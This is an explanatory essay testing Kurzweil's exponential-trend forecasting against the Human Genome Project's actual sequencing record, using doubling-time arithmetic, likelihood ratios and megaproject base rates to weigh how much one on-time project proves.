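# Do exponential trends in technology justify near-term predictions of milestones?

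## How does an exponential trend become a predicted date?

Extrapolation is one of the most common ways to forecast what technology will be able to do, and when. A forecaster takes a quantity that has been measured for some years, such as the number of transistors on a chip, fits a curve to the measurements and extends it into the future. If the quantity has grown by a constant percentage each year, the trend is exponential, and the forecaster can easily calculate when it will reach any chosen level. The forecaster then predicts the date of a milestone by matching it to a particular level. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who is probably the method's best-known advocate, has used it to predict when the internet would spread, when the world would run on solar power and when computers would match the human mind.

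### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity that grows exponentially gains the same percentage in every period, while one that grows linearly gains the same amount. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes exponential growth as expanding "by repeatedly multiplying by a constant". The time such a quantity takes to double, called its doubling time, stays the same however large the quantity becomes. A quantity growing at 100% a year doubles in one year, at 41% in about two years, and at 7% in a little over ten.

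| Year | Linear: add 1 per year | Exponential: double every year | Logarithm (base 10) of the exponential column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3.01 |

The last column rises by 0.60 per row, apart from rounding. A chart with a logarithmic scale applies this transformation to its vertical axis, so equal ratios take up equal distances. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential trend therefore appears as a straight line, which can be extended with a ruler. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

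On an ordinary chart, the same growth looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees them covering less than 1% of the water, leaves for a few weeks, and returns to find the lake covered, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128.

### Four premises and a formula

Spelled out, the argument from a trend to a date has four premises:

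1. Some measurable quantity has grown exponentially up to now.
2. It will go on growing at the same rate.
3. The milestone arrives when the quantity reaches a certain level, L.
4. The forecaster knows L.

Write x for the present level and T for the doubling time. After t years the quantity stands at x × 2^(t/T). Setting that equal to L and solving for t gives the date:

**date = now + T × log₂(L / x)**

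The base-2 logarithm of a ratio is the number of doublings needed to reach it. A factor of 8 takes 3 doublings, a factor of 1,000 takes about 10, and a factor of a million takes about 20.

In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) said he applied this reasoning in the mid-1980s to the ARPANET, the US defence department network from which the internet grew. It was going from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and doubling every year. Ten doublings multiply by roughly 1,000, so he expected ten to twenty million nodes, and a worldwide network, by the mid-1990s. By his own account, he predicted 1995 or 1996 and it happened in 1993 or 1994. Nobody can say exactly how many nodes make a network "a worldwide phenomenon", but the predicted date depends only slightly on the number. If the right number had been 80 million instead of 10 million, the date would have moved by three years, because 80 million is only three more doublings.

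### The genome example

Kurzweil most readily cites the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, which was planned to take 15 years. In the 2007 talk, he said that researchers had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome in 1989, and that mainstream scientists asked how anyone could do the whole thing in 15 years. Seven and a half years into the project, he said, researchers had finished 1%, and the sceptics felt vindicated. But 1% doubled seven more times is 100%, he said, "and that is exactly what happened."

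Take the sceptics' side first. At a constant pace of 1% per 7.5 years, the other 99% would need about 740 more years. Now put the same 1% into the formula. L / x is 100, log₂(100) is 6.64, and with a doubling time of one year the project ends 6.6 years later, some 14 years after it began and inside its schedule. (Kurzweil rounds up to seven doublings, which overshoots to 128%.)

His starting figure is 0.01%. Going from 0.01% to 1% is a factor of 100, and so is going from 1% to 100%, so 1% is halfway up a logarithmic chart. If growth is exponential, a project at 1% halfway through its allotted time is on schedule. The doubling time for both halves is 13.5 months.

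Kurzweil's account changes between tellings. In 2001 he said the critics had predicted "thousands of years". In the 2005 book, he said they expected a century or longer, after allowing for some improvement in methods. In *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 column in The Christian Science Monitor, he said the project finished two years early. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the project's own records support any of this.

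He uses the example to justify predicting dates for other milestones. In a magazine profile, *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, O'Keefe (2007) reports Kurzweil's belief that humanity as a whole is near that 1% moment in its technological growth. From this, Kurzweil predicts that computers will surpass human intelligence by 2027 and that the "Singularity", his name for a time when technology advances too fast for unenhanced people to comprehend, will arrive by about 2045.

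### The law of accelerating returns

A single project can't support dates like those. Kurzweil bases them on a general claim, the "law of accelerating returns", set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He argues that technology is an evolutionary process and that such processes build on their own results, as people use one generation of tools to build a more capable one. On this account, the "returns" of the process, meaning its speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power, therefore grow exponentially.

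Kurzweil backs this with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose V is proportional to W, and W accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Then W grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, which itself rises exponentially as the machines become more useful, and the growth rate rises too. He calls the result "double" exponential growth and sees it in the historical data. By his figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

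Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, accepts that exponential growth eventually ends for any single method, or "paradigm". He describes each paradigm as following an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. As one paradigm matures, he argues, pressure builds for a successor, and the overall exponential trend is made up of these successive curves. By his count, integrated circuits were the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected transistors to stop shrinking no later than 2019 and something else, probably three-dimensional circuitry, to take over. He considers the resources behind the whole process "relatively unbounded".

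So the law is mainly a defence of premise 2, and it claims more than the date formula needs. The formula assumes a constant doubling time, whereas Kurzweil's doubling time shrinks. We can calculate the difference this makes from the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines. On that curve, the doubling time in 2001 is about 1.2 years, and $1,000 buys about 4.5 billion calculations per second. He estimates that one human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which is 22 doublings higher. At a constant 1.2 years per doubling, $1,000 would buy that much in 2027. On his accelerating curve it does so around 2023, so the acceleration brings the date forward by only about four years.

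Kurzweil also states the law far more loosely. In the Monitor column it is "a continual doubling of capability about every year", which he applies to nanotechnology and, through that, to solar panels. Unlike transistors or DNA letters, "capability" has no unit to count, so no record could show whether premise 1 holds. A critical account, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), describes him as treating the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, which is well beyond what a fitted curve can show. He has kept the core of the law. The Cato Institute's review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives it as the claim that information technologies become exponentially better and cheaper.

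### Which errors are cheap and which are expensive

The argument is appealing largely because premise 4 seems to need little precision. If the forecaster's estimate of L is off by a factor of ten, the predicted date moves by log₂(10), or about 3.3, doubling times, whether the milestone is five doublings away or fifty. With a doubling time of one year, that is a little over three years.

Kurzweil relies heavily on the fact that, under an exponential trend, a large error in the target moves the predicted date only slightly. He estimates the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, and any of those numbers could be badly off. He replies that an error of a factor of 100 would move the date by about six years, and that errors of orders of magnitude "only shift the prediction by a relatively small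 number of years". The arithmetic is right, but it is remarkable that a forecaster can predict the decade of a milestone without being able to define the milestone to within a factor of ten.

Errors in the present level x shift the predicted date just as little, since x enters the formula through the same ratio. For example, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. For Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is eleven times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings, which take 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about two years if it doubles every seven. A forum analysis, *METR's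 data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten if one asks for 80% reliability, but that this changes timelines by no more than about a year because it is "just a level-shift".

The cheapness depends on a short doubling time, though. For a quantity that doubles every ten years, the same tenfold error costs 33 years.

An error in T has a different effect, because T multiplies the whole wait. If the true doubling time is 50% longer than forecast, the wait is also 50% longer, which adds more years the further off the milestone is. In the genome example, with a doubling time of 12 months, the project finishes 6.6 years after the halfway mark. At 18 months it takes 10 years and overruns by two and a half, and at 24 months it takes just over 13 years and overruns by nearly six. In both slower cases the sceptics would have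 been right that the project would miss its deadline, though their figure of 740 years would still have been far too high.

In a 2008 column, Kurzweil wrote that solar power was doubling every two years and would therefore meet all the world's energy needs within 20 years, or ten doublings. Ten doublings would take 30 years if each took three years, and 40 if each took four. At the two-year rate, even a tenfold mistake about the world's energy needs would have shifted the predicted date by less than seven years.

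A tenfold error in the level shifts the predicted date by 3.3 doubling times, while a 50% error in the doubling time shifts it by half a doubling time for each doubling that remains. The two shifts are equal when 6.6 doublings remain, as they did when 1% of the genome had been sequenced. Closer to the goal, the error in the level matters more. Further away, the error in the doubling time does, and over the 22 doublings to Kurzweil's brain-equivalent computer its effect is more than three times as large. People nevertheless tend to argue about the level in long-range forecasts, where the doubling time matters more.

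Kurzweil warns in his 2005 book against applying exponentials too aggressively, "without modeling the appropriate pace of growth". He cites the internet share bubble of the late 1990s, when, by his account, internet use kept growing smoothly while investors priced in much faster growth.

### Separate premises, separate evidence

Each of the four premises can fail while the other three hold, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. Premise 1 is a matter of measurement and curve-fitting, and it needs a long enough record. A short record may fit either an exponential or a straight line because, as Kurzweil points out, a short stretch of an exponential looks straight. Premise 2 is about the future, so no fit to past data can establish it alone. It also needs an account of what drives the growth and what could stop it, for which Kurzweil offers his cascade of S-curves.

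Premise 3 gets the least attention, perhaps because in the genome case it is nearly true by definition. The quantity was the share of the genome that researchers had sequenced and the milestone was all of it, so L was 100% and nobody had to estimate it. The brain forecast has no such link between level and milestone, because $1,000 may buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second without any machine thinking like a person. Kurzweil concedes this in the 2001 essay, which calls the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In *The Singularity*, a talk for the online magazine Edge, he admits that the software is the more controversial part and that without it one has "an extremely fast calculator". He answers that knowledge of how the brain works is also growing exponentially. This is a second trend argument, which needs its own quantity, doubling time and level, and he gives no level at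 which the brain would count as understood.

The genome example has the same problem if the milestone is understanding the genome rather than sequencing it. Kurzweil has written that the project's completion was only the start of a "more daunting process, which is to understand it". Researchers could always state what fraction of the letters they had read, but there is no such fraction for understanding the genome, so the formula can't give a date.

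## Did the Human Genome Project follow an exponential schedule?

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a 15-year schedule, and its leaders declared the sequence complete in April 2003. Kurzweil is right that it finished about two years early, but only partly right about how it did so. The project spent most of the 1990s on other work, multiplied its output in 1999 and 2000, and then added finished human sequence at an almost constant rate until the end. Growth over the last four and a half years averaged close to one doubling a year, but it was not steadily exponential.

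Any check of the project's schedule has to distinguish the draft sequence from the finished sequence. Sequencing means reading the order of the bases, the four chemical letters of DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion of them. The machines of the 1990s read roughly 500 bases at a time, so laboratories broke the DNA into random overlapping fragments, read each region several times, and used computers to piece the readings together. Four or five readings per region give a draft sequence, which covers most of the genome but has gaps and more errors than a finished one. For a finished sequence, laboratories typically made eight to ten readings per region, then closed the gaps and resolved doubtful bases, to a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases.

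### Maps first, sequence later

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) led the American part of the project. Their first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), reported that slightly more than 5 million bases of human DNA had been sequenced, in many short stretches. That was 0.17% of the genome. In the best laboratories, one person with one machine could produce about 2,000 finished bases a day. At that rate, sequencing 3 billion bases would take about 4,000 years of daily work.

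The bigger obstacle was price. Finished sequence cost $2 to $5 a base, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. NIH and DOE expected to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion, on the entire project. At 50 cents a base, sequencing would use half of that budget. The agencies therefore decided not to consider any project as large as a whole human chromosome until the price fell to 50 cents. Until then they would fund pilot projects, with a five-year goal of 10 million human bases.

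So the planners deliberately left most of the sequencing for later. They planned to have only about 0.3% of the genome sequenced in long stretches a third of the way through the schedule.

Researchers spent the early years mapping the human chromosomes, so that they could tell where a sequenced fragment belonged, and practising sequencing on organisms with smaller genomes. They finished the genetic map in September 1994, released the yeast genome in April 1996 and published the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* in September 1997. At the five-year mark, the project's newsletter, *Human Genome News*, ran the headline "Genome Project Finishes Fifth Year Ahead of Schedule" (1995). The headline was fair for the maps, but the laboratories had barely begun sequencing the human genome.

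Kurzweil is right that the planners expected sequencing to speed up. In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, Collins and Galas revised the goals in 1993 to have laboratories sequencing 50 million bases a year by 1998, counting all organisms. They noted that this goal "assumes an exponential increase in sequencing capacity over time". At a constant 50 million bases a year, the human genome alone would have taken 60 years, so nobody running the project can have been relying on a constant pace.

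Collins and Galas warned that laboratories could not yet sequence fast enough for the whole genome, and they did not rely on the trend continuing by itself. They estimated that finishing by 2005 would require an immediate $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. The agencies' combined budget in 1993 was $170.6 million, against a projected need of $218.9 million.

In 1995 genome scientists debated a proposal to produce a quick draft of the human genome and finish it later, but decided it was premature. Nobody had yet shown that laboratories could produce long, accurate finished sequence from most of the genome, which is full of repeats. The methods were also still changing quickly, and the scientists wanted costs to fall further. They launched pilot projects instead, which ran until March 1999. By then, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion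 of Pilot Project*, a statement by the NIH institute in charge, eight teams had sequenced over 480 million bases, 260 million of them to the finished standard. The price had fallen to between 20 and 30 cents a base, about half the limit set in 1990, and full-scale production began that month.

Only a tiny percentage of the genome had been sequenced at the project's halfway point because the time had gone into preparation. Extrapolating from that percentage to a finish centuries away was therefore a mistake. A builder who spends half the schedule on drawings and foundations has no finished rooms at that point either. The project's faster progress in the second half can be explained the same way, without an exponential curve.

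### The arithmetic of the 1998 plan

By October 1998, eight years into the project, laboratories around the world had finished 180 million human bases, or 6% of the genome, and sequenced 111 million bases from other organisms. The total was more than three times the 1993 goal of 80 million bases for all organisms together. NIH and DOE then published a third plan, which moved the completion date from 2005 to the end of 2003 and added a draft by the end of 2001.

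The planners called this goal "audacious" because it meant going from 6% to 100% in about five years. About 2,820 million bases remained. After an initial increase, a constant output of about 540 million a year would cover them by the end of 2003.

The planners gave two different figures for the increase in capacity they needed, probably because the figures belong to different deadlines. In the text, they wrote that capacity would have to expand "two- to threefold". That would fit their goal of one billion finished bases by the end of 2001, which required about 820 million more in a little over three years, or roughly 255 million a year, 2.8 times the existing 90 million. In their table, capacity rises more than fivefold, to the 500 million finished bases a year they wanted by the end of 2003.

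Even at 500 million bases a year, finishing the last two billion from scratch would have taken four years, not two. But by then the laboratories would already have those regions in draft, with much of the reading done, and would mainly have to fill gaps and correct errors.

On either figure, the planners wanted capacity to grow by a factor of between two and six in five years. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by 32. They could ask for so little growth because a laboratory that produces the same amount every month still adds steadily to its total, and can reach 100% on time if the monthly amount is large enough. Kurzweil's argument requires the total to grow by a constant percentage, but the 1998 plan didn't depend on that.

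### Fifteen months of rapid growth

The plan's target date for the draft lasted about four months. In February 1999, when less than 15% of the genome was available in any form, Francis Collins, who led the NIH side, met the heads of the largest sequencing centres in Houston. *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (Collins, 2001) describes the calculation he brought. Once they had scaled up, the five biggest centres might make up to 36 million readings a year. At 500 bases per reading and a 75% success rate, that is 13.5 billion bases, enough to cover a genome of 3 billion bases about 4.5 times. That coverage was sufficient for a draft, so he proposed to have 90% of the genome in draft by the spring of 2000, some 18 months sooner than planned.

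The directors argued for most of the day. Some centres would have to increase production tenfold in a few months, and experience suggested that increases of more than two- or threefold in a year "were almost never successful". A forecaster who extrapolated from that experience would have predicted a much later date. The directors still agreed to the new goal, which Collins calls a "rather outrageous promise".

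By September 1999 the centres had fallen well behind the projections they had made in May. Output then rose quickly. After the centres began to install new machines in June 1999, capacity rose about eightfold in eight months, and by January 2000 they were reading 1,000 bases a second around the clock. The public databases passed one billion human bases in November 1999 and two billion in March 2000. The White House hosted the announcement of the draft on June 26, 2000.

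Over roughly fifteen months, draft coverage rose from about 10% of the genome to more than 90%. That ninefold increase is 3.17 doublings, so the average doubling time was about 4.7 months, far shorter than the year in Kurzweil's story. Once the machines were running at full speed, growth was roughly linear rather than exponential, at about a quarter of a billion bases a month. The second billion bases took about four months, and the roughly 700 million more needed to reach 90% took about three.

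A good part of the speed also came from producing a draft instead of a finished sequence. A draft takes about half as many readings and doesn't require the slow work of closing gaps. Between June 1999 and June 2000, the draft grew rapidly, while the amount of finished human sequence only doubled.

### Machines, money, scale and a competitor

Better machines were essential. The older sequencers separated DNA fragments on slabs of gel, while the new ones used thin tubes called capillaries and were more efficient. The new machines had only just entered production in 1999 and performed poorly for the first few months. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos note in *The Human Genome Project*, an April 2003 retrospective, that the project's funders had helped pay to develop the capillary method. This is decent evidence for Kurzweil's idea that advances in technology help produce further advances. It explains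 why sequencing could speed up, but not why it did so in 1999 rather than two years earlier or later.

Funding strongly affected the timing. In March 1999, NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American centres, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre in England for the following twelve months. The funders also concentrated the work. NIH phased out centres that could not keep up, DOE moved its sequencing into a single institute, and five large centres expected to do 80 to 85% of the total. Automation was worthwhile at that scale, and the most automated centres could process more than 100,000 sequencing reactions in 12 hours. By November 2002, finished sequence cost less than 9 cents a base.

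Celera Genomics was formed in May 1998 to sequence the human genome. Weitzman, in *The Celera paper*, reports that it ran 300 automatic sequencing machines and made 175,000 readings a day. In nine months it read 14.8 billion bases, enough to cover the genome about five times, according to Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001). Celera combined these readings with the public project's data, so its result was not independent of that project. Still, in two years the company had built a sequencing operation on the scale of the public one. By 1999 the speed of sequencing depended heavily on how many machines an organization was willing to buy.

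How much the rivalry sped up the public project is unclear. Collins accepts that competition gave the centres an added incentive, but thinks it "misguided" to suggest that they had been taking it easy or would not have made the same advances anyway. He is not a neutral witness, and the dates give some reason to doubt him. The project's scientists rejected the idea of a draft sequence in 1995, adopted it five months after Celera was founded, and moved the draft's target date forward by 18 months the following February. Collins and colleagues also acknowledge fears that the human genome might end up available only by paid subscription.

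However, the public centres would probably have scaled up around March 1999 even without Celera, because the pilot projects were due to end then, sequencing had become cheap enough, and capillary machines were coming onto the market. Celera's influence is easier to see in the centres' haste and in the decision to produce a draft before the finished sequence.

### How fast did the finished sequence grow?

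Kurzweil's story is about completing the genome, so finished sequence is the fairest quantity to test it on. Three later figures add to those from 1990 and 1998. In October 2000, the public project had 835 million finished bases. About a year later, Maher's *A Flood in Genomics* quoted Collins's figures of 55% finished and another 42% in draft. *Why the first human genome cost three billion dollars*, the page for a FoundMyFitness interview with the geneticist George Church, gives 92% of the whole genome for April 2003. The table converts these percentages into bases using a rounded genome size of 3 billion, and the doubling times and monthly gains are calculated from the base counts.

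| Date | Finished human bases (millions) | Share of genome | Doubling time since previous row | Average gain per month (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1990 | 5 | 0.17% | – | – |
| October 1998 | 180 | 6% | 20 months | 2 |
| October 2000 | 835 | 28% | 11 months | 27 |
| November 2001 | 1,650 | 55% | 13 months | 63 |
| April 2003 | 2,760 | 92% | 23 months | 65 |

The first doubling time is rough because some of the scattered sequence from 1990 would not have met the later standard. Even so, the amount of finished sequence clearly grew more slowly before 1998 than in the two years after. From October 1998 to April 2003, it doubled every 13.7 months on average, which is close to what Kurzweil claims. Over the full 13 years, the average doubling time was 17 months.

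Almost any path could produce an average like that. The last column shows that the laboratories added about the same amount each month from late 2000 onwards, so an ordinary chart of the final two and a half years would be nearly a straight line. The doubling time lengthened because a constant monthly gain is a smaller and smaller share of a growing total.

Annual capacity followed a similar path. It rose from 90 million finished bases in October 1998 to over 1,400 million in November 2002, an average of one doubling every 12.4 months. But most of the growth came in the first two years. Output had already reached an annual rate of about 1,000 million bases by the end of 2000, and capacity rose by less than half over the next two years.

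### Kurzweil's figures against the record

Kurzweil's starting figure of one ten-thousandth of the genome would be 300,000 bases. The figure in the 1990 plan is 5 million, about 17 times as many. With that correction, one doubling a year would have produced a whole genome by the middle of 1999.

Kurzweil's best-known figure, 1% at half-time, is also too low. The halfway point of the 15-year project was the spring of 1998. If laboratories had finished only 1% by then, they would have needed to sequence another 150 million bases in six months to reach the 6% recorded in October, but planners at the time put capacity at 90 million bases a year. Even at double that capacity, laboratories would have added only 90 million in six months, which would put the half-time share at 3%. The true share was probably between 3% and 5%. In his column for The Christian Science Monitor, Kurzweil dates the 1%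 to the mid-1990s, which may well be right, but that was before the halfway point.

The corrected figure strengthens his argument. The project was 3% to 5% complete in the spring of 1998, and doubling that share every year would have brought it to 100% between the summer of 2002 and the spring of 2003. The project finished in April 2003. Starting from 1%, doubling would have taken until near the end of 2004.

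The record provides no good reason to have chosen a doubling time of one year. A forecaster in October 1998 who took the growth rate from the 1990 and 1998 totals would have calculated a doubling time of 20 months and predicted a finish in mid-2005, in line with the original schedule but two years later than the actual finish. Growth had probably been faster in the most recent years, so using only those years would have given an earlier date. The agencies could project a finish at the end of 2003 by assuming one increase in capacity and a steady rate after it.

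In another version of the story, Kurzweil (2006) wrongly said in a talk that researchers had finished 2% of the genome after ten years. In October 2000, ten years in, they had finished 28% and had over 90% in draft. Getting from 2% to 100% would have taken 5.6 more doublings, so even at his rate of one a year, the project would have ended in 2006, after its deadline. The 2% figure is also inconsistent with 1% after seven and a half years, unless the doubling time was two and a half years.

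In the same talk, Kurzweil said that the price of sequencing a base fell from $10 in 1990 to 2 cents in 2004, halving every 19 months. The project's price for finished sequence fell more slowly, from between $2 and $5 a base in 1990 to under 9 cents in late 2002, halving every 26 to 34 months. He may have been counting rougher sequence, which is cheaper.

At the project's midpoint, when sceptics felt vindicated, the researchers doing the work were optimistic about finishing on time and within budget, according to DOE's *Human Genome Project Passes Midpoint* (1998). This was an official progress page, however, and was unlikely to report anything else. Collins and colleagues recall that many scientists in the mid-1980s thought the idea crazy or premature, and that they themselves had moments of "great anxiety" in the 1990s that the project might fail.

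### What "complete" meant

The Human Genome Project's leaders had to define what counted as finishing the genome. The aim in 1990 was the complete sequence of human DNA, but they finally measured themselves against a goal of 95% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy. DOE's *Research Goals* gives the result in April 2003 as 99% of that part, while Collins and colleagues give about 98%. So the project beat its target, but the target left out long stretches of highly repetitive DNA, such as those around the centromeres, the points where the two copies of a chromosome are joined before a cell divides.

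Stopping there was sensible, because the methods of the time could not handle the remaining regions and researchers looking for disease genes had most of what they needed. But it left about 8% of the genome unread. By the date formula, going from 92% to 100% takes 0.12 of a doubling, or about six weeks at one doubling a year, but it actually took 19 years.

The difficulty was repeated sequences. Where the same sequence recurs for hundreds of thousands of letters, a reading of 500 letters could belong almost anywhere in it, and more readings of that length don't help. Researchers needed machines that could read tens of thousands of letters or more at once. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, an international group named after the caps at the ends of a chromosome, used such machines to produce a gapless human genome, published in 2022. It lacked the Y chromosome because the cells they used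 did not contain one. Researchers completed a Y in 2023.

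## How much does one project finished on time prove?

The Human Genome Project finished on time, and Kurzweil presents this as support for a general law of technological progress. How much support it gives depends on how likely the project was to finish on time without the law. If good management and enough money would probably have got it done on time anyway, its success is weak evidence for the law.

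Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. To update a belief, you convert its probability to odds, multiply the odds by the ratio, and convert the result back to a probability.

### A worked example with invented numbers

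Suppose a project like this one has a 90% chance of finishing on time if Kurzweil's law is true. Suppose also that if the law is false, good planning, generous funding and a commercial rival still give it a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who thought beforehand that the law had a 20% chance of being true had odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 0.375, or a probability of about 27%. On these numbers, that person should become slightly more confident in the law but still think it is probably false.

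A late finish would have been stronger evidence against the law than the on-time finish was for it. A late finish has a 10% chance if the law is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so the ratio is 0.25, and the 20% belief falls to about 6%. It takes more than three on-time projects to offset one late project. A forecaster who lists only the successes therefore leaves out the more informative cases.

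The 90% is probably too high. A law that technology grows exponentially doesn't by itself give a doubling time for DNA sequencing, and on Kurzweil's own figures a doubling time of 18 months instead of 12 would have made the project late. If the project had only an even chance of finishing on time under the law, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, and the on-time finish lowers belief in the law from 20% to 17%.

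Kurzweil does sometimes give a doubling time. In his 2007 talk, four years after the genome project ended, he put it at "11, 12, 13 months, depending on what you're measuring". That is a far more specific claim, and he would have deserved a lot of credit for it if he had applied it to the genome in 1990.

### Picking the success afterwards

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster chose the genome project before anyone knew how it would end. Suppose instead that he looks back over 20 ambitious projects, each with an independent 10% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all 20 were late is 0.9^20, or 12%, so he has an 88% chance of finding at least one success to cite. If the law is true and each project had a 90% chance, he is almost certain to find one. The likelihood ratio is then only 1 / 0.88, or 1.14.

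| Invented case | Probability if the law is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-run project, chosen in advance, finishes on time | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| A typical project, chosen in advance, finishes on time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| At least one of 20 typical projects finishes on time | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 22% |

A typical project that finishes on time is good evidence for the law if the forecaster chose it in advance, but almost no evidence if he picked it out of 20 after seeing the results. Counting all 20 would be a much better test, because about 18 would finish on time if the law were true and about two if it were false.

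Kurzweil published his versions of the genome story from 2001 to 2008, all after the White House had announced the draft. He may not have deliberately looked for a success, since the genome project was famous and writers don't usually illustrate exponential progress with a project that missed its deadline.

Judging ambitious architecture by a single building can be misleading. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that builders completed the Guggenheim Museum Bilbao on time and on budget, while the Sydney Opera House overran its budget by 1,400%. Someone who knew only about Bilbao would think such projects were quite safe.

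Flyvbjerg finds the same fault in an influential theory about large projects. In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve problems, and that the two errors roughly cancel out. Kurzweil's story has a similar moral, that sceptics see how much work is left but overlook how much the methods will improve. But Hirschman had studied only 11 projects, and he told a colleague that he had deliberately biased his analysis "to emphasize unexpected successes". An earlier study by Sawyer that inspired him covered 10 to 15 projects and left out the failures. Flyvbjerg's own data cover far more projects, and he writes that too many of them never produced the creativity Hirschman's theory relies on.

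### How often do large projects finish on time?

The 10% chance in the example is close to Flyvbjerg's estimate that about one megaproject in ten finishes on schedule. He defines megaprojects as complex ventures that typically cost $1 billion or more, and includes "big science" among them. The genome project, with its planned budget of $3 billion, belongs in that group.

A reference class is a group of comparable past cases. To forecast a new project, you collect similar projects that have ended, measure how far each departed from its plan, and assume that the new one will probably do about as well. In an interview with Thought Economics, Flyvbjerg recommends this method because planners' own judgements of risk are biased, usually towards optimism. He helped develop and popularise it, so he is not neutral, though he says independent scholars have confirmed its accuracy.

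His database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, they come from over 20 fields and 136 countries and go back to 1910. Dan Gardner, Flyvbjerg's co-author, told Mind Tools (2023) that the data came from more than 160 countries. He gave three results:

- Just under half of the projects came in on budget.
- About 8.5% came in on budget and on time.
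- About 0.5% also delivered the benefits that their promoters had promised.

The 8.5% leaves out projects that finished on time but over budget, so the full share that finished on time must be at least 8.5%. Delays cost money, so punctual projects are presumably at least as likely as others to stay on budget. If nearly half or more of the punctual projects did so, then at most about 18% of all projects finished on time. One in ten is therefore a reasonable estimate of a typical project's chance of finishing on time, though perhaps a little low.

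Some of Flyvbjerg's other figures are less reliable. In 2014 he estimated that one project in ten succeeds on cost, one in ten on schedule and one in ten on benefits, and multiplied these to conclude that one in a thousand succeeds on all three. Multiplying them is correct only if the three are independent, but he writes that delays cause both cost overruns and benefit shortfalls. In the later database, five projects in a thousand succeed on all three, and nearly half are on budget, compared with one in ten in the 2014 estimate, possibly because the database includes smaller projects.

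Other evidence also suggests that large projects usually run late. Flyvbjerg cites preliminary results in which dams took 45% longer than planned on average. With the same overrun, the genome project would have ended in 2012. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) cites Merrow's analysis of 318 industrial megaprojects, the vast majority of which might count as failures when schedule, budget and benefits are considered together. Flyvbjerg also cites Merrow for a number of industrial projects that finished on time and on budget, so success in this class is rare but possible.

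If only one large project in ten finishes on time, the genome project was unusual in doing so. Perhaps exponential progress is the reason, which would support Kurzweil. This argument has a ratio of 9 in the second row of the table.

But exponential progress evidently doesn't make projects easy to plan, even in information technology, where Kurzweil's law is supposed to apply most clearly. Flyvbjerg describes large computing projects as even riskier than other megaprojects. One in six becomes an extreme case, with an average cost overrun of 200%. These figures are for cost rather than time, so they don't prove that the projects were late, but projects that triple in cost seldom finish on schedule.

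The genome project was also not a typical large project, as its planners spent more than half of the 15-year schedule on maps, pilot projects and better methods before they started full-scale production. Flyvbjerg recommends this approach, which he calls "think slow, act fast": plan and test thoroughly, then execute quickly. He thinks most failing projects go wrong at the start. By his account, then, this project had a much better chance than one in ten, with or without a law of accelerating returns, so 60% is a fairer estimate than 10% of its chances if the law is false.

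### What made sequencing predictable

By the time the laboratories began full-scale production in 1999, their work had five features that made its finishing date unusually easy to predict:

1. The target was countable. The genome has about 3 billion bases, and the project's leaders had written down how accurate the finished sequence must be.
2. Researchers measured progress in the same units as the target. Every finished base brought the total one base closer to the goal, so nobody needed a theory of how one was related to the other.
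3. The method worked. Pilot projects had already produced finished sequence in large amounts, at a price the funders could afford.
4. Many machines could share the work. Laboratories in different countries could sequence different regions at the same time, and a failed reading in one of them didn't stop the rest.
5. Money could buy output. If the project fell behind, its funders could pay for more machines and staff and expect more sequence in return.

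Under these conditions, a manager can predict the finishing date by dividing the remaining work by the rate of output, and doesn't need an exponential trend.

The repetitive regions that the project left unread had all of these features except a working method. Without one, more money and more of the same machines would not have helped.

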